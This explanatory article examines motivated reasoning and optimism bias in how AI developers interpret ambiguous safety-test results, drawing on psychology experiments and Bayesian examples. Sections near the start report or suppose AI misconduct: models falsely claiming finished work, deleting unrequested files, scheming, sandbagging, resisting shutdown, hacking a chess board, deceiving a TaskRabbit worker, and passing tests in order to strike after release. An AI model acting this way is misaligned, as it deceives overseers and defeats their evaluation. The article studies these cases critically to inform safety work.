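# Motivated reasoning and optimism bias in technology developers' risk judgments

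## The claim about AI developers and the psychology behind it

Motivated reasoning is reasoning biased toward a conclusion the person wants to reach. Optimism bias is expecting better outcomes for oneself or one's own project than the evidence supports. Psychologists have studied these effects since at least the 1950s, and other researchers have looked for them in company founders, programmers and the managers of dangerous machines. Since at least 2014, writers on artificial intelligence have made related arguments about the people who build the most capable AI systems. The claim is that developers who gain from a system's release tend to interpret worrying evidence about it too favorably.

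The claim about developers concerns motivated reasoning in people, but some researchers have recently applied the term to AI models. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) uses it to describe language models that explained away risks after experimenters gave them a profit objective.

### Why a worrying result is hard to interpret

"Troubling model behavior" means an action or test result that might show dangerous aims but also has harmless explanations. For example, during testing before release, a model might report in one run that it has finished a task it never started, and in another delete files that nobody asked it to touch. This may be a bug, perhaps because training rewarded the appearance of finished work. It may be an artifact of the test, if the prompt pushed the model toward the behavior. Or it may be an early sign that the model pursues aims its developers never intended and will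 conceal them when doing so is useful. Staff at OpenAI had to judge which explanation was right in such cases in 2025 and 2026.

Harmless explanations for worrying AI behavior are often good ones. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, found that much of the evidence for "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, could be explained in more ordinary ways. In the best-known anecdote, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, and posed as a blind person to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA. People who repeat the story tend to leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance on tests, the researchers had told the model to give wrong answers, so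 it may simply have been following instructions.

Summerfield and colleagues make a similar point about models that "resist" shutdown after an experimenter has told them both to finish a task and to switch off. A model given conflicting instructions about which of two desserts to recommend would presumably waver too, and nobody would consider that a danger to humanity. They also object that a study of cheating at chess defined hacks to include unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones, but they accept its finding for OpenAI's o3 model, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of its games.

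Good behavior in a test is also ambiguous. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2022) points out that a capable system with bad objectives may have a reason to pass its tests, because it can pursue those objectives better after it is released. Planes and nuclear plants don't pose this problem because they can't try to look safer than they are. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists motive among the things that remain hard to measure, partly because models sometimes pretend to have the aims their developers want. Repeating a test may therefore do little to resolve the ambiguity.

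The team has to judge what the behavior means, and its members have something to lose. If the worst reading is right, the release slips, perhaps for months, while a competitor goes ahead. Employees who own shares may see them fall in value. The researchers who trained the model lose standing. Anyone who joined the company to make AI safe has to consider that they may have helped build what they feared. If the behavior is a bug, fixing it may take a patch and a few days' work.

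### Where the argument comes from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the claim with a story. A research group tests a promising general AI in a sandbox, a closed test environment. Anyone who still objects, whom Bostrom calls Cassandra after the prophet nobody believed, has five things against her: earlier alarms proved false, cars and robots have for years grown safer as they grew smarter, the sandbox results are excellent, large industries and distinguished careers depend on the technology, and the researchers are excited and have too much invested to pull back. They release the system, which had cooperated only while it was weak, and it strikes. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn".

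In this list, only the industries, careers, excitement and investment are motives. The false alarms, the safety trend and the sandbox results are evidence, and they would mislead even a team with no stake in the outcome. We therefore can't tell from the story how much the motives add. The story is still relevant to the team that hopes it has found a bug, because Bostrom imagines a system that malfunctions in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the failure believe they have learned something valuable and trust the next system they design more.

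Carlsmith took the release decision apart more systematically. He asks why anyone would deploy a system that will in fact seek power in ways its makers did not intend, and he separates what the decision-makers believe about the system from the costs and benefits they count. His diagram amounts to a simple expected-value rule. Let p be the probability the decision-makers give to the system being misaligned in this sense, A the value they expect from releasing it if it is aligned, and M the value they expect if it is not. They release it if

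(1 − p) × A + p × M

exceeds the value of the best alternative, such as more testing. Profit, power, prestige, the thrill of discovery and the need to keep up with a competitor all raise A, and some of them may raise M too, since even a misaligned system can make money for a while. The accuracy of p depends on other things in Carlsmith's account: how hard the developers looked, how good their tests are, whether the system deceived them, and how well they reason in general.

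Carlsmith allows that some developers could be "overconfident" about their own systems, but he does not trace that overconfidence to the profit or prestige at stake. The claim about motivated reasoning is that a large potential reward lowers a developer's estimate of the risk. An executive who puts the risk at 10 percent and releases the model for the money knows that she is gambling, but she does not know it if the prospect of the money has already lowered her estimate to 1 percent.

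Carlsmith also describes incentives for caution. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders, and a developer who releases a lethal enough system may be among its victims. He worries about useful systems that seem to behave well, and does not expect companies to deploy ones that blatantly misbehave. Evidence about systems that seem to behave well also leaves the most room for a hopeful interpretation.

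*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (Seth Herd, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the psychological argument. Herd, who studied the brain basis of cognitive biases before he moved to AI alignment, argues that bias has more influence where direct evidence is thin, and that evidence on the big questions about advanced AI is very thin. He cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is trustworthy only where the environment is regular, the expert has had enough practice, and feedback is fast and clear. Chess players and firefighters work under these conditions, but people who predict the behavior of future AI get little or no feedback.

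Herd also thinks that small biases multiply. He imagines a scientist who reads both sides but favors one way of framing the question, and he assigns a multiplier to each stage of her thinking: 1.25 for framing, 1.1 for selecting evidence, 1.12 for evaluating it and 1.1 for remembering it. The product is about 1.7. Applying the same four multipliers again for the influence of people she respects gives about 2.9, which he reduces to 2.3 because the biases won't all push the same way. A claim that deserves even odds then seems to her 2.3 times as likely to be true as false, or nearly 70 percent probable.

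These figures only illustrate how modest distortions could add up. Herd calls the framing multiplier a "pure wild guess". For the evaluation multiplier, he takes a typical finding from studies of political bias, that people rate agreeable evidence 12 percent higher, and treats it as a 12 percent shift in the odds. No study has measured the total. He also thinks motive explains only part of the bias he is adding up, since people's existing beliefs produce some of it even when they don't want a particular conclusion to be true.

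Herd writes about everyone who thinks about AI risk, but company staff differ from that group at least in debugging models every day. This gives them quick feedback, though mostly about ordinary faults. Someone who has traced a hundred strange outputs to bugs will reasonably expect the next one to be a bug too, even if they own no shares in the company and have no release date to meet. Motives can also push people toward alarm. Summerfield and colleagues warn that researchers who worry about AI may over-interpret "rogue" behavior.

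### Kunda's theory of motivated reasoning

Much of the later discussion starts from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's 1990 review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants to reach a particular conclusion.

Accuracy goals usually reduce bias. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions, but only when the experimenters created that expectation before people saw the evidence. If this holds for AI staff, a company that wants careful verdicts should tell its staff, before anyone opens the test logs, that they will have to defend their verdicts.

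Kunda argues that directional goals work through memory. A student who wants to believe that she will succeed academically recalls her past successes more readily than her failures, and may form a theory of why her personality suits academic work. Each thing she recalls may be true, but she doesn't notice that she searched only part of her memory, or that she could have argued the opposite if she had wanted to believe it. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she borrowed from two colleagues.

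People who want to reach a particular conclusion still try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they reach that conclusion, Kunda writes, "only to the extent that reason permits". An experiment she ran with William Klein shows both the bias and its limit. Every participant saw the same man get a perfect score on a sample of history questions. Some expected to have him as a partner in a trivia game, others as an opponent. Those who expected to play against him rated his ability lower than the others did, though still above average. They also thought that the average student was better at the task and that luck played a larger part in performance, and both beliefs make a perfect score less impressive.

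The experimenters assigned the roles at random, and a role carried no information about the man's ability, so differences in what participants already believed can't easily explain the result. Many other studies rule out that explanation less well, and psychologists still dispute whether such studies can separate the effect of a motive from the effect of a prior, meaning how probable a person thought a claim was before seeing the new evidence.

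People also need enough information to justify a biased conclusion. In several experiments, people liked a stranger more if they expected to interact with that person. In another, men who expected to date a woman liked her no more than men who expected only a brief meeting, but they knew little about her beyond her tastes in things like food and color. Kunda took this to mean that the men had too little information to justify liking her more. A long record of an AI agent's work, with hundreds of steps and several possible causes for each mistake, gives developers plenty of material for a justification. They would have much less if the model did the same forbidden thing in every run.

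Most AI staff presumably want to know whether the model is safe and also want it to be safe. Kunda suspected that in such cases wanting to be accurate can make the bias worse, because a person who thinks harder also finds more justifications for the conclusion they want. She presented this as an intuition that ran against the common view, and noted that nobody had yet seriously tested it.

### Related biases

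Other biases can lead to the same optimistic judgment, and several don't depend on wanting a particular outcome. For example, a programmer may underestimate how long a job will take because she pictures the steps and forgets the interruptions.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Directional motivated reasoning | Reasoning that a wish steers toward a particular conclusion | A fan blames a defeat on one fluke play and expects to win the rematch |
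| Optimism bias | Expecting better outcomes for oneself or one's project than the evidence supports | A smoker accepts the cancer statistics but thinks his own lungs will hold up |
| Planning fallacy | Underestimating how long one's own task will take, even when similar tasks are known to have overrun | A family allows a week to paint the kitchen, though the last two rooms took a month each |
| Illusion of control | Believing one has more influence over an outcome than one has | A gambler throws the dice gently to get a low number |
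| Overestimation | Rating one's own performance too high | A student expects 90 points on an exam and gets 70 |
| Overplacement | Ranking oneself too high against others | An average driver is sure she drives better than most of her colleagues |
| Overprecision | Being too sure that one's beliefs are right | A traveler is certain of the departure time, doesn't check, and misses the train |
| Self-serving bias | Judging what is fair or true in a way that favors one's own side | Two flatmates each claim to do most of the cleaning |
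| Normalization of deviance | A group's gradual acceptance of departures from its own safety standards | A workshop gives up safety goggles after months without an eye injury |

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the habit of coming to accept departures from safety standards as normal. The habit can grow out of near misses, events that could have ended badly but did not, partly by luck. A worker hit on the cheek by a splinter may see this as proof that goggles are unnecessary or as a warning that the next splinter may hit an eye.

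Vague standards make some of these errors easier. In research that Kunda describes, people were more likely to rate themselves above average on traits open to several interpretations, such as sensitivity. They were less likely to do so when the experimenters gave them a specific definition of the trait. By the same logic, if a company defines a dangerous result in writing before a test, its staff have less room to change the definition afterward.

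### Four explanations for a false reassurance

Suppose the team in the earlier example reports that the behavior was a test artifact, the company releases the model, and customers then encounter the same behavior with worse effects. There are at least four possible explanations, though outsiders who see a reassuring statement followed by a bad outcome may readily call it bias.

The team may have held a biased belief, meaning that its members sincerely believed what they reported, partly because they wanted to release the model.

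The developers may also have made an honest error, in which case a person with nothing at stake would have drawn the same conclusion from the same logs. Informed people disagree about AI risk. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differ mainly over forecasts and over what causes what, and rarely over current facts. They make no claim about the speakers' motives. Their finding is consistent with honest disagreement, but nobody can check forecasts yet, and Herd expects bias to have the most effect on beliefs of that kind. A developer being more hopeful than her critics is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of bias.

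A third possibility is that someone called the behavior an artifact without believing it. One form of this is strategic misrepresentation, in which a person tries to win approval or money with a forecast they don't believe. For example, a builder might bid low for a contract while already planning to charge more.

Finally, someone may have failed to pass information on. An engineer may have understood a result correctly, but the executive who approved the release never heard about it, or heard a version that managers had softened.

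Each explanation requires different evidence. Private messages that contradict the public statement point to a knowing misstatement. Records of who received which report, and when, can show that people stopped passing a warning along. To distinguish biased belief from honest error, an investigator has to show that having a stake changed the judgment, ideally by giving the same logs to people with and without a stake and comparing their verdicts. Companies seldom have such a comparison on record, so a single incident will rarely prove bias even if bias affected the judgment. The remedies differ too. Outside reviewers may correct a biased belief, but they can't help if the warning never reaches them, and they will repeat an honest error if they rely on the same inadequate test.

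## How people treat unwelcome results

In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested whether people judge bad news more harshly than good news. They showed everyone the same result from a medical test they had invented and varied only what the result meant.

### The saliva test

Participants in one experiment thought they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, others that it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color, so the result was bad news only for those who had been told that green meant healthy.

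In one experiment, people who got a bad result on a test they gave themselves waited longer to accept that the test was finished and were more likely to repeat it. They also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the result. In another experiment, participants judged a student's intelligence from unflattering information they uncovered one card at a time. In an essay quoted by Decision Science News, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert described how people who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something nice to say, while people who disliked him stopped after a few.

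Ditto and Lopez concluded that people need less information to accept a conclusion they like than one they dislike. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) treat this as an effect on how much people think, and contrast it with effects on which arguments and comparisons they use. A team at an AI company might spend three days debugging after a worrying log but only glance at a clean one. Even if every fault they find in the worrying test is real, the clean test may have had as many that they missed because they didn't look.

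Retesting only after bad results can greatly raise the chance that a dangerous model passes, even when nobody misreads a result. Suppose such a model fails a safety test in half of its runs. A team that runs the test once will see a pass half the time. A team that repeats the test after each failure, up to three runs in all, and accepts any pass will end with a pass seven times out of eight. The second team's mistake is letting the last run replace the earlier ones instead of counting them all.

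The saliva experiment can also be explained without motivated reasoning. Most people believe they are healthy, so a result that shows a deficiency is surprising as well as unwelcome. Suppose 5 percent of people have the deficiency and the test is wrong 10 percent of the time. Someone with a bad result then has only about a 32 percent chance of having the deficiency, while someone with a good result is more than 99 percent likely not to have it. Even a person who didn't care what the result was would have more reason to retest after a bad one. Ditto and Lopez could make the two groups' prior beliefs about their health similar, but the bad result was probably still more surprising.

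### How far people move after good and bad news

A later experiment used numbers, which makes it easier to compare people's revisions with the evidence they received. In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) scanned the brains of 19 people aged 19 to 27 while asking how likely they were to experience each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each answer, participants saw how often the event happens to people in similar circumstances (the base rate). They estimated their risks again in a second session.

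In the paper's illustration of the task, a person who had put her risk of cancer at 40 percent gets good news when she learns that the base rate is 30 percent, and she lowers her estimate to 31 percent. Another person, who had said 10 percent, gets bad news from the same base rate but raises her estimate only to 14 percent.

The researchers then calculated how strongly the size of each person's revision depended on the size of the original error. The average coefficient was 0.72 after good news and 0.33 after bad news. If these are plain slopes, an extra ten points of error went with about seven extra points of revision when the news was good, but only about three when it was bad. After good news, all 19 participants had a higher coefficient, and 15 of them also made larger revisions on average.

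Sharot and colleagues checked several simple explanations for the pattern. Participants remembered the unwelcome base rates as well as the welcome ones. In half of the scanning runs, they estimated the chance that an event would *not* happen, so a preference for low numbers could not explain the pattern. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for how common the events were and how familiar and upsetting participants found them.

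The brain scans add less evidence. Activity in a region of the right frontal lobe tracked the size of errors after bad news. It tracked them less closely in people who scored high on an optimism questionnaire, but that comparison was between groups of 11 and 8 people. The researchers also cautioned that their participants had read statistics about possible events, which are easier to interpret wishfully than events a person has lived through. They did not know whether the asymmetry would appear after real outcomes. The participants' position was like that of a developer who reads that a model failed 4 percent of its safety tests, not one whose own files an AI agent has just deleted.

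### Whether the optimism is a statistical artifact

Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (2011) that much of the older evidence for optimism bias could be a statistical artifact. In the usual study, people compare their own risk with the average person's. If the group's average answer is "below average", researchers call the group optimistic, because its members can't all be safer than their own average.

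Suppose that 5 people in 100 will get a disease and that everyone knows who they are. Each person rates their own risk on a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely). The 95 who will stay healthy answer −1, because their true risk of zero is only a little below the average of 5 percent. For the average answer to be zero, each of the other 5 would have to answer +19, but the scale stops at +3. The average answer is therefore −0.8, and the group looks optimistic although every member knows the truth. Small samples make this worse, since 20 people drawn from the group will include none of the future patients about a third of the time.

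Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, extended the criticism to the task used by Sharot and her colleagues. Their first objection was that the task compares people's beliefs about themselves with a statistic about other people. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, reject the criticism but give a clear example of it. A man thinks that his own chance of being robbed is 10 percent and that the figure for people like him is 40 percent. He then learns that the true figure is 30 percent. This is good news, because robbery is rarer than he thought. If he still believes he is safer than others by the same proportion, he should lower his own estimate to about 7 percent. The original scoring, however, classifies 30 percent as bad news because it is higher than 10, so it would treat his move to 7 percent as a refusal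 to learn.

Even with the right classification, a rational person can look biased. To estimate her own odds of an event, she multiplies the odds for people in general by a likelihood ratio, which expresses what she knows about herself. The ratio is below 1 if she has reason to think she is safer than average, for example because she never smoked, and above 1 if she has reason to think she is at higher risk. When she learns the true base rate, she replaces her old guess with it and keeps the ratio. The table shows the result for people who guessed a base rate of 40 or 20 percent and then learned that it was 30.

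| Likelihood ratio | Good news: guessed 40%, learns 30% | Bad news: guessed 20%, learns 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (safer than average) | Own risk falls from 25.0% to 17.6%, by 7.4 points | Own risk rises from 11.1% to 17.6%, by 6.5 points |
| 1 (average) | Falls from 40% to 30%, by 10 points | Rises from 20% to 30%, by 10 points |
| 2 (less safe than average) | Falls from 57.1% to 46.2%, by 11.0 points | Rises from 33.3% to 46.2%, by 12.8 points |

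Everyone in the table is unbiased, yet those with reason to think they are safer than average revise their estimates more after good news, and those with reason to think they are at greater risk revise theirs more after bad news. Shah and colleagues ran a similar simulation with 52 rational agents, most of them with ratios below 1, and the agents appeared optimistic.

The critics also proposed a test with pleasant events. Truly optimistic people should revise their estimates more when they learn that a pleasant event is more likely than they thought, and less when they learn that it is less likely. If the pattern instead comes from the events' low base rates, people should look pessimistic about rare pleasant events. Discover Magazine's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* called this prediction crucial. Shah and colleagues reported that people did look pessimistic. Across five experiments they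 found no evidence of optimistic updating, and they concluded that nobody yet had a robust test for it.

### The reply and later tests

Garrett and Sharot answered each objection with data. Two earlier studies had asked participants to guess the base rates and used those guesses to classify news as good or bad. The asymmetry remained, because the original method had misclassified only a small number of trials. The simulated agents had an average likelihood ratio of 0.70, but real participants averaged 1.12 in one of Garrett and Sharot's earlier data sets and 1.55 in another group's data. Ratios above 1 should produce apparent pessimism, if anything. Participants' updates also differed more from a rational agent's after bad news than after good news.

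The argument from average ratios is weaker than it looks, because an average slightly above 1 is compatible with many people thinking they are safer than others. For example, ratios of 0.5 and 2 cancel each other, but their average is 1.25. Garrett and Sharot acknowledge a version of this point. The direct comparison with rational agents is better evidence because it uses each person's own estimates.

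Garrett and Sharot objected that the critics had made up some of the statistics on pleasant events, since no agency records how many people attend a friend's birthday party. Most of the critics' base rates were also low. Garrett and Sharot then simulated participants who guessed at random and moved their guesses a random part of the way toward the base rate. With the critics' base rates, all 1,000 runs showed false optimism about unpleasant events and false pessimism about pleasant ones. With base rates centered on 50 percent, about 5 percent of runs showed a significant difference, the rate expected by chance.

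Their new experiment, which used the balanced base rates, covered 54 everyday events that might happen to the 142 participants in the next month. For unpleasant events, people revised their estimates by an average of 10.66 points after good news and 6.62 after bad news. For pleasant events, the averages were 8.71 and 7.79, a smaller but still statistically significant gap.

The simulation supports part of the critics' case because it shows that the task can produce apparent optimism even when no participant is an optimist. Garrett and Sharot reply that their earlier studies either had errors of equal size on both sides or corrected for the difference. The 2011 study found no significant difference in the size of the initial errors, but with 19 people it could easily have missed a moderate one. In the 2017 experiment, the researchers excluded 56 of their 200 recruits because a questionnaire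 suggested they might be depressed, so the result applies to fairly cheerful people.

*Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* compared healthy and depressed people and gives some support to each side. Healthy participants revised their estimates for unpleasant events by 12.49 points after good news and 7.98 after bad news. Depressed participants showed no significant asymmetry on the same task, which is some evidence against the view that the task alone creates the effect, although the two groups may have started from different estimates. For pleasant events, however, the healthy group revised its estimates by 7.82 points in both directions. The study was too imprecise to establish that people treat the two kinds of event differently.

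Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in *Optimism where there is none*, using three preregistered versions of the task with neutral events, which people have no reason to hope for or fear. They still found asymmetric updating. If this is right, some of the asymmetry in earlier studies may have had nothing to do with wishes. Garrett and Sharot (2023) reanalyzed the data and claimed to find statistical errors. They also ran the original task with neutral events and found no asymmetry. The replication atlas at FORRT, an open-science project, lists no other attempt to repeat the study by Burton and colleagues, so the only failed replication comes from the researchers whose theory the study challenged.

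More recent research has mostly examined when the asymmetry grows or shrinks. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* reports a weaker bias during the pandemic, because people responded less to good news. The paper attributes this more to how people dealt with uncertainty than to a wish for a pleasant outlook. Dolan (2026), in *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias*, describes a study in which people with symptoms of depression were too pessimistic about future pleasant events. A preregistered meta-analysis, *Belief Updating Deficits in Depression*, also focuses on how depressive symptoms relate to updating. Neither was designed to settle whether the asymmetry in healthy people is an artifact. Hutmacher and colleagues reviewed the dispute in 2025 and considered it far from settled.

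Studies have repeatedly found the asymmetry for unpleasant personal events, but its size and cause remain uncertain. The coefficients of 0.72 and 0.33 are therefore not a sound basis for correcting an AI company's risk estimates. Punit Shah, lead author on the 2016 critique, made a similar objection to existing policy in a statement carried by Medical Xpress (2021). Governments already adjust the projected time and cost of large projects for optimism bias, and he wanted researchers to re-examine the evidence before it guided policy any further.

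The dispute affects the saliva test much less, because Ditto and Lopez did not ask for probabilities or supply base rates. Their experiment is also closer to a developer's situation, because participants had a single result and had to decide whether to believe it.

### Why a motive is hard to tell from a prior

The innocent explanation of the saliva test applies to much of the research on motivated reasoning. People often expect what they want, so a welcome result is usually an expected one. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand explain the consequences for political psychology in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020). In a typical experiment, Democrats and Republicans read about a study of gun control. Everyone reads the same description of the methods, but the experimenters choose at random whether the result favors gun control or counts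 against it. Each side rates the methods more highly when it likes the result.

This could be directional motivated reasoning, but it could also reflect prior beliefs, because the experimenters randomized the result and not the motive, and Democrats and Republicans also believe different things about guns. Someone who has read ten good studies that point one way has reason to suspect a mistake in an eleventh that points the other way, whatever she would like to be true. Tappin and his colleagues argued that designs of this kind often can't show that motives affect reasoning, but they did not conclude that motives have no effect.

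Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, describe an observational equivalence problem, in which two different processes lead to the same observed behavior. They imagine a climate skeptic who dismisses a scientific report and accepts an article that calls global warming a hoax. He may be protecting his opinion, or he may want the truth but distrust scientists and trust the outlet that published the article. He ends up with the same false belief either way, but in the second case the error doesn't come from a wish to protect his opinion.

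To change someone's mind, it helps to know whether they reject a finding because they distrust its source or because they are protecting their opinion. Someone who distrusts the source may accept the same finding from a person they trust, while someone protecting their opinion needs a reason to stop. An AI engineer, for example, might dismiss a warning from outside testers because their last four warnings were mistaken, or because acting on it would delay the launch. Better evidence should persuade the engineer in the first case, but in the second it may only give them more to dispute.

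Psychologists disagree about how an unbiased reader would evaluate evidence. Hutmacher and colleagues describe one view, that it is rational to examine unexpected evidence more critically because it is more likely to contain a mistake. Another view is that readers should judge a study's methods the same way whether or not the result suits them, because that has no bearing on the study's quality. Experiments can't settle which rule people should follow, since they only show which one people do follow.

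The first view also assumes that people formed their priors without bias. A team may have become confident that its models are safe by explaining away earlier warnings. If it now dismisses a new warning because of that confidence, its reasoning this time may be sound, but it starts from a biased prior.

### An example with three warning signs

Suppose a model shows three independent warning signs during testing, each five times as likely to appear if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. By Bayes' rule, an unbiased reader multiplies the odds of danger by 5 for each sign, or by 125 in total. If she starts with a 10 percent probability of danger, the odds rise from 1:9 to 125:9, a probability of about 93 percent.

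A second reader also starts at 10 percent but wants the model to be safe. He gives each sign only the square root of its proper weight, about 2.2 instead of 5. Together the signs multiply his odds by about 11, and he ends at about 55 percent.

A third reader weighs the evidence correctly but starts at 1 percent, perhaps because she has tested many similar models and never found a dangerous one. Her odds rise from 1:99 to 125:99, a probability of about 56 percent.

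| Warning signs seen | Unbiased, starts at 10% | Discounts warnings, starts at 10% | Unbiased, starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 36% | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 74% | 36% | 20% |
| 3 | 93% | 55% | 56% |
| 4 | 99% | 74% | 86% |

If the second and third readers each write a memo after the third sign, both will put the probability of danger slightly above 50 percent. A critic who started at 10 percent and reached 93 percent may accuse both of playing down the evidence, but only the second reader has done so. The critic cannot tell from their conclusions alone which of them is biased.

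The assumption that the signs are independent matters too. If all three came from one faulty test, they would count as a single sign, and an unbiased reader who started at 10 percent should reach only 36 percent. A reader who believed that the signs partly overlapped could reasonably end at 55 percent. He may sincerely believe this and defend it in technical terms, but he may still find it plausible because he wants the model to be safe.

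### Designs that could separate them

The easiest way to tell the table's second and third readers apart is to ask each for a probability before the test and again after each sign. After one sign, the second reader is at 20 percent and the third at 5 percent, but the second reader's odds have little more than doubled while the third's have risen fivefold. The answers have to be recorded before the results are known, since someone who already knows the results may misremember what she expected. After a fourth sign, their probabilities would differ again, at 74 and 86 percent.

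Even then, the second reader may be discounting the result because he underweights evidence in general, not because he wishes it were false. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* compares people's revisions with those of a rational agent and finds widespread "conservatism", or updating that is too weak. Experimenters can distinguish the two explanations by using reassuring results. Suppose the second reader, now at 55 percent, sees a result that is five times likelier if the model is safe. His estimate will fall to 36 percent if he gives this result the same reduced weight as bad news, but to 20 percent if he discounts only bad news and gives this result full weight.

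A reader may have a legitimate reason to treat good and bad news differently. For example, the company's alarms may be less reliable than its all-clears. Experimenters can reduce this problem by asking people to judge a test before they know its result. Hutmacher and colleagues describe one such experiment, published by Celniker and Ditto in 2024. Participants first stated whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. They then rated the methods of a fictitious study of the policy. Only some knew the study's result. Participants' beliefs and preferences both contributed to the bias in their ratings.

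This is better evidence of a motive than most studies provide, because the researchers measured belief and desire separately, but they did not assign either one. As Hutmacher and colleagues point out, people may believe a policy works because they support it, or the other way around, and two questions on a form can't fully distinguish these possibilities.

An experimenter can avoid this difficulty by supplying the prior. In *Belief updating*, an economic experiment, participants learned the starting probability of each state of the world, from one in six to five in six, and revised it as evidence came in. Some stood to gain equally from either outcome, while others stood to gain more from one of them. Participants showed no sign of giving good news more weight than bad when only money was at stake. This counts against the idea that a financial interest biases every judgment it affects. But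 the evidence in such a task has a known strength, so it leaves much less room for interpretation than an AI agent's log.

A convincing test with AI staff would combine these methods. The experimenters would have to choose at random which reviewers stood to gain from the model's release, and give all of them the same starting information. Before seeing any results, the reviewers would write down how much more likely each possible result would be if the model were dangerous than if it were safe. They would then read the same mix of worrying and reassuring logs, and estimate the probability that the model was dangerous after each one. If the reviewers who stood to gain changed their estimates less than the others after worrying logs, but just as much after reassuring ones, differences in prior belief could not easily explain the result.

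## How a professional stake affects the reading of evidence

Researchers have run experiments much like this on students and accountants. In the best-known one, participants read about a road accident instead of an AI agent's logs, and the researchers randomly assigned which interpretation would benefit each participant. Random assignment largely solves the problem of separating the effect of a motive from that of prior beliefs, because the two sides start with the same beliefs on average.

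### The motorcycle case

In the 1990s, the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and several colleagues turned a real Texas lawsuit into a bargaining exercise. In the case, a motorcyclist who had collided with a car sued the driver for $100,000. Students paired as plaintiff and defendant read the same 27 pages of facts and testimony, then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. Every five minutes without a deal cost each of them $5,000 in legal fees. If they did not settle, the defendant paid what a judge had awarded after reading the same file.

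Before the talks began, both students guessed the judge's award and earned a small reward for coming close. In *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, Claudia Landeo (2014) notes that in one version the students knew the other side would not see their guesses, so a plaintiff had nothing to gain by inflating the guess.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) studied 49 pairs of MBA students who bargained as plaintiff and defendant over a case in which the judge had awarded $30,560. In the 26 pairs that received no extra instructions, plaintiffs' guesses of the award were almost twice as high as defendants' on average, a gap of $21,783. Nine of those 26 pairs failed to settle.

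Across all 49 pairs, the guesses of students who settled had differed by $6,562 on average, and the guesses of those who failed to settle had differed by $41,800. This suggests that biased guesses prevent agreement, but a stubborn person might both guess in her own favor and refuse to compromise. Babcock and Loewenstein had already addressed this problem in a 1995 experiment with Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer, in which the only thing they changed was when people learned their roles.

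### Learning one's role before or after reading

In the 1995 experiment, some students learned their roles before they read the file. The others learned theirs only after they had read the file, guessed the award and named a fair settlement. Both groups had the same money at stake when they bargained.

According to Landeo, the pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often and took longer when they did. Their guesses about the award also differed in the self-serving direction. David Autor's MIT course slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), give the researchers' hypothesis that it is easier to read information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate already formed.

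The comparison rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that plaintiffs and defendants fail to agree because both want the money, since students in both groups wanted it. Stubborn people should also have been equally common in both groups, because chance decided who learned their role early. The groups differed in whether the students had a side while they were reading.

After bargaining for up to half an hour, the students rated how much weight a judge would give to each of 16 arguments, eight for the plaintiff and eight for the defendant. The two sides disagreed more about these weights when they had known their roles from the beginning, but some of the disagreement may have come from the bargaining itself.

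The timing result resembles Kunda's point that accountability reduced bias only when people expected it before they saw the evidence. An AI company could apply this by having engineers interpret a test log before they learn which model produced it or whether a release depends on it. This would be difficult in a small company where everyone knows the schedule, but easier for a reviewer from another team, who could write down an interpretation before speaking to the people who trained the model.

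A later replication gives reason to doubt the size of the effect. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Early knowledge of roles again made settlement less frequent, but the effect was substantially smaller. They also used a Bayesian analysis to compare the original finding with a model of no effect, and the new data gave most of the credibility to the model of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner attributed this result to the smaller effect size and still considered their replication successful.

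They also found that self-serving judgments about the legal arguments accounted for the whole link between learning roles early and failing to settle. This fits the original explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison of settlement rates because experimenters cannot assign such judgments at random. Together, the two experiments give fair support for the direction of the effect but little basis for estimating its size elsewhere.

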